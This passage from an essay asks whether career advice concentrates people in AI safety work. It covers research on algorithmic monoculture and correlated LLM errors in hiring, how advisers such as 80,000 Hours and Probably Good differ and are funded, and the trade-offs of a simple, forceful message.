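|---|---|---|
| You use private judgement | 6.56 | 6.51 |
| You use the shared list | 6.74 | 6.54 |

You do better with the list whatever the other graduate does. But if you both use it, you each get 6.54, less than the 6.56 you would each get if you both ignored it. When two people follow the same list, the second gets the list's second choice, along with any mistake in it. Someone who judges independently often arrives at a different first choice, which is usually better than somebody else's second choice.

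The loss here is under half a percent, and a much more accurate list would leave both graduates better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, with any number of firms and sources, the group still gets at least half of the best possible total when each firm picks the source that is best for itself. In the proof, if other firms have already hired candidates who make up at least half of the best total, the group has that value. If not, at least half is still available, and firms would have switched to the sources that lead to those candidates if doing so were better for them.

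Kleinberg and colleagues call this reassuring, although losing half would be a lot. The guarantee requires that each source is more likely than not to put any two options in the right order. If a source can be wrong about this without limit, the loss has no limit either. In career advice, this could happen if every adviser undervalued the same kind of work for the same reason. The model also leaves out the time people waste on applications, so it probably understates the harm of sharing a list.

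Asking several chatbots is a weak remedy for crowding. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random.

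### Do other advisers recommend something different?

Probably Good covers more causes than 80,000 Hours, and says it gives more weight to uncertainty and offers tools for making decisions more than conclusions. This matters to someone choosing between global health and AI, but the two advisers differ less within AI safety. Probably Good has said that it tends to send people who already share 80,000 Hours' priorities to 80,000 Hours, because it specialises in them. When Probably Good relaunched its calls, it thanked 80,000 Hours for input that had been "instrumental in shaping" the programme, and advised people to apply to both. The cooperation makes sense, but someone set on AI safety may get only one opinion.

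Coefficient Giving funds both Probably Good and High Impact Professionals (HIP). *Probably Good General Support 2024*, published under the funder's former name, Open Philanthropy, records a grant of $2 million over two years. Coefficient Giving also extended HIP's funding by two years. This doesn't mean that it tells advisers what to recommend, and it backs organisations with different priorities. Coefficient Giving's *Going bigger* describes the funder's first grants for policy careers, including one for people seeking posts in EU governments, and new support for students choosing thesis topics. A shared funder could deliberately pay for variety, but if it overlooked a career route, several advisers would struggle to pay for work on it.

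Some variety comes from individual advisers at 80,000 Hours, who don't have to repeat an official line. The talk on the job market warned listeners that they might be deferring too much, and that a job can be impactful without being on the 80,000 Hours job board. It encouraged them to make "different bets as a community", for example by working on American state policy or the policy of smaller countries when everyone else wants to work in Washington. It also warned against choosing work just because nobody else does it, since some areas are neglected for good reason. This is better advice for a group than a ranked list, but far fewer people hear a talk than read the list.

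### The case for a simple message

All these corrections make the advice harder to follow, and that could do more harm than the crowding does. Suppose a field has 20 places, and one applicant in 200 would do 100 units of good there while the rest would do one unit each. A forceful message attracts 400 applicants, two of them exceptional. If employers recognise both, the 20 people they hire do 218 units of good. A careful message that attracts only 200 applicants brings in one exceptional person, and the 20 hires do 119 units. The extra 200 applicants might spend 20 hours each on applications, or about two working years in total, which seems a small loss by comparison.

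The argument depends on employers being able to recognise exceptional people. If they chose at random, both messages would give them a one-in-ten chance of hiring one, and the extra applicants would have wasted their time. MATS's evidence that applications only weakly predict mentors' ratings puts employers somewhere between choosing at random and recognising exceptional people reliably. Better selection would strengthen the case for the loud message, but until employers have it, some of the extra applicants will apply without improving who gets hired.

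Concentrating people in AI safety may also be right. If AI risk is much more pressing than the other problems and the returns to work on it fall slowly, a second thousand people there could do more good than the first hundred somewhere else, and a list that spread people out for variety would do harm. The theory of shared advice shows that a choice's popularity is poor evidence that it is right, but not that the choice is wrong. Publishing headcounts and acceptance rates wouldn't weaken a good case for AI safety, but setting target shares too low might.

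In 2023 the advisers also felt comfortable recommending technical AI safety despite crowding, because people who failed to get in could use their machine learning skills in policy, security or a well-paid job. That is less reassuring now, because hiring managers expect demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. If it does, people who don't get into AI safety will be looking for other work in the same shrinking market.
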